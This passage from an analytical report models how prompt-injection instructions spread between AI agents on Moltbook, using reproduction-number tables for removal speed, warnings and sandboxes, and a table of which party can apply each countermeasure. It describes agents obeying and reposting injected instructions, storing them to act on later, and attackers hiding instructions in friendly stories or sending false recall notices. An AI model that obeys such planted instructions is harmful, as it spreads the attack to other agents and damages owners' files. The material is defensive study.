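Fewer readers see a post if the platform removes it quickly. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, *R* fell below 1 only if the platform removed each copy within 7.5 minutes. Human moderators would struggle to work that fast, so the platform would need an automatic response. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which set hard limits on how often an agent can act or use its tools. A platform could similarly hold all new posts containing a certain link if the number of such posts suddenly jumped. However, an attacker might trigger this limit on purpose to suppress a competitor's link.

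Removing an injected instruction from the platform doesn't help agents that have already saved it. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that meet in pairs and shows that an infection spreads if the chance of catching it in an encounter is more than twice the chance that an affected agent recovers in one round. If the chance of catching it is 40%, at least 20% of affected agents must recover each round to stop it from spreading.

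A cleaned agent can pick up the injected instruction again, so owners or platforms should remove the remaining copies first, or give cleaned agents a warning that makes them more resistant to it.

A platform could also recall a post by telling every agent that had fetched it to delete anything saved from it. Moltbook probably has the records to do this, but no published study appears to have tested a recall. A recall would not reach private messages or copies on other sites. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) mentions injections that agents store and act on later, so an owner might see no sign of a problem when the recall notice arrives. An attacker could also send a false notice to make agents delete useful notes.

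Some researchers have tried to spread a cure from agent to agent, the way the infection spreads. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* points out that the cured agents then all retrieve the same piece of text and lose their variety. This loss matters on a forum with votes, because agents that think alike are worse at correcting one another. The paper proposes diagnosing and cleaning each agent separately instead.

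### When two measures are enough

In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, *R* was 4 if copies stayed visible for at least 30 minutes. The table adds faster removal of posts and a warning that reduces obedience by 43%, as the strongest warning did in the AgentWorm tests.

| Measures | Readers per copy | Share that obey and repost | *R* | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.40% | 4.0 | 980 |
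| Removal after 15 minutes | 500 | 0.40% | 2.0 | 800 |
| Removal after 12 minutes | 400 | 0.40% | 1.6 | 640 |
| Warning | 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | 860 |
| Removal after 12 minutes and warning | 400 | 0.23% | 0.9 | 11 |

Removal after 15 minutes halves *R* but reduces the total only from about 980 posts to 800, because each post still leads to two more. Removal also slows the outbreak and makes it more likely to die out by chance at the start. The totals for an *R* above 1 assume that the outbreak doesn't die out early. Neither removal after 12 minutes nor the warning stops the spread on its own, but together they bring *R* to about 0.9, and outbreaks end after about 11 posts on average.

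That margin is small. If affected agents save the instruction and repost it at five check-ins, *R* could rise to about 4.6. Owners would then also need to limit how long the instruction lasts, for example with a sandbox. A sandbox that stopped all reposting after the first visit would return *R* to 0.9.

The calculation also assumes that the measures work independently. A filter and a warning may both stop crude commands but miss the same instruction hidden in a friendly story. Adding the warning then does little against the texts that get past the filter, which are the ones that spread. Combining measures that fail for different reasons works better. Fast removal based on how often a link appears doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, and a sandbox works even if the model follows the injected instructions.

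### Who can apply each measure

No single party controls all the factors in *R*. The next table gives the main options and what they cost honest users.

| Measure | Who can apply it | What it mainly reduces | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting limits | Platform | Copies per affected agent | Active agents can post less |
| Duplicate and link checks | Platform | Readers per copy | Some repeated comments and popular links disappear |
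| Scanning and removal | Platform | Readers per copy | Some harmless posts disappear, especially those about security |
| Warnings | Owner, developer or platform | Share that obey | Agents may cooperate less |
| Source labels | Platform and developer | Share that obey | Agents may ignore useful advice |
| Approval before posting | Owner | Share that repost | Takes time and makes agents less independent |
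| Sandbox | Developer or owner | Time before recovery | Agents lose useful changes to their files |
| Recall notices | Platform and developer | Time before recovery | False notices could delete useful notes |

Government guidance on platforms like Moltbook is at an early stage. Australia's industry department commissioned the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, but the report doesn't commit the government to any policy. Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents meet strangers' agents on the open internet to assume that any of those strangers' agents may be hostile. They recommend that organisations either limit their own agents to narrow tasks or let them deal only with agents that follow shared standards. They also say much of the infrastructure for such standards is immature, and that nobody can yet monitor whole populations of agents in open environments.

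Moltbook is easier to control than the open internet because one company, Meta, runs it. Meta can limit posts, remove them and change the instruction file without anyone else's agreement. It can't turn on a sandbox on an owner's computer, but it could require safer settings for joining if it could check them reliably.

Owners have less reason to prevent spread than to prevent damage to themselves. Blocking commands protects an owner's files, but stopping the agent from reposting mostly benefits strangers. This is a strong argument for developers to turn on protections by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for OpenClaw's sandbox.
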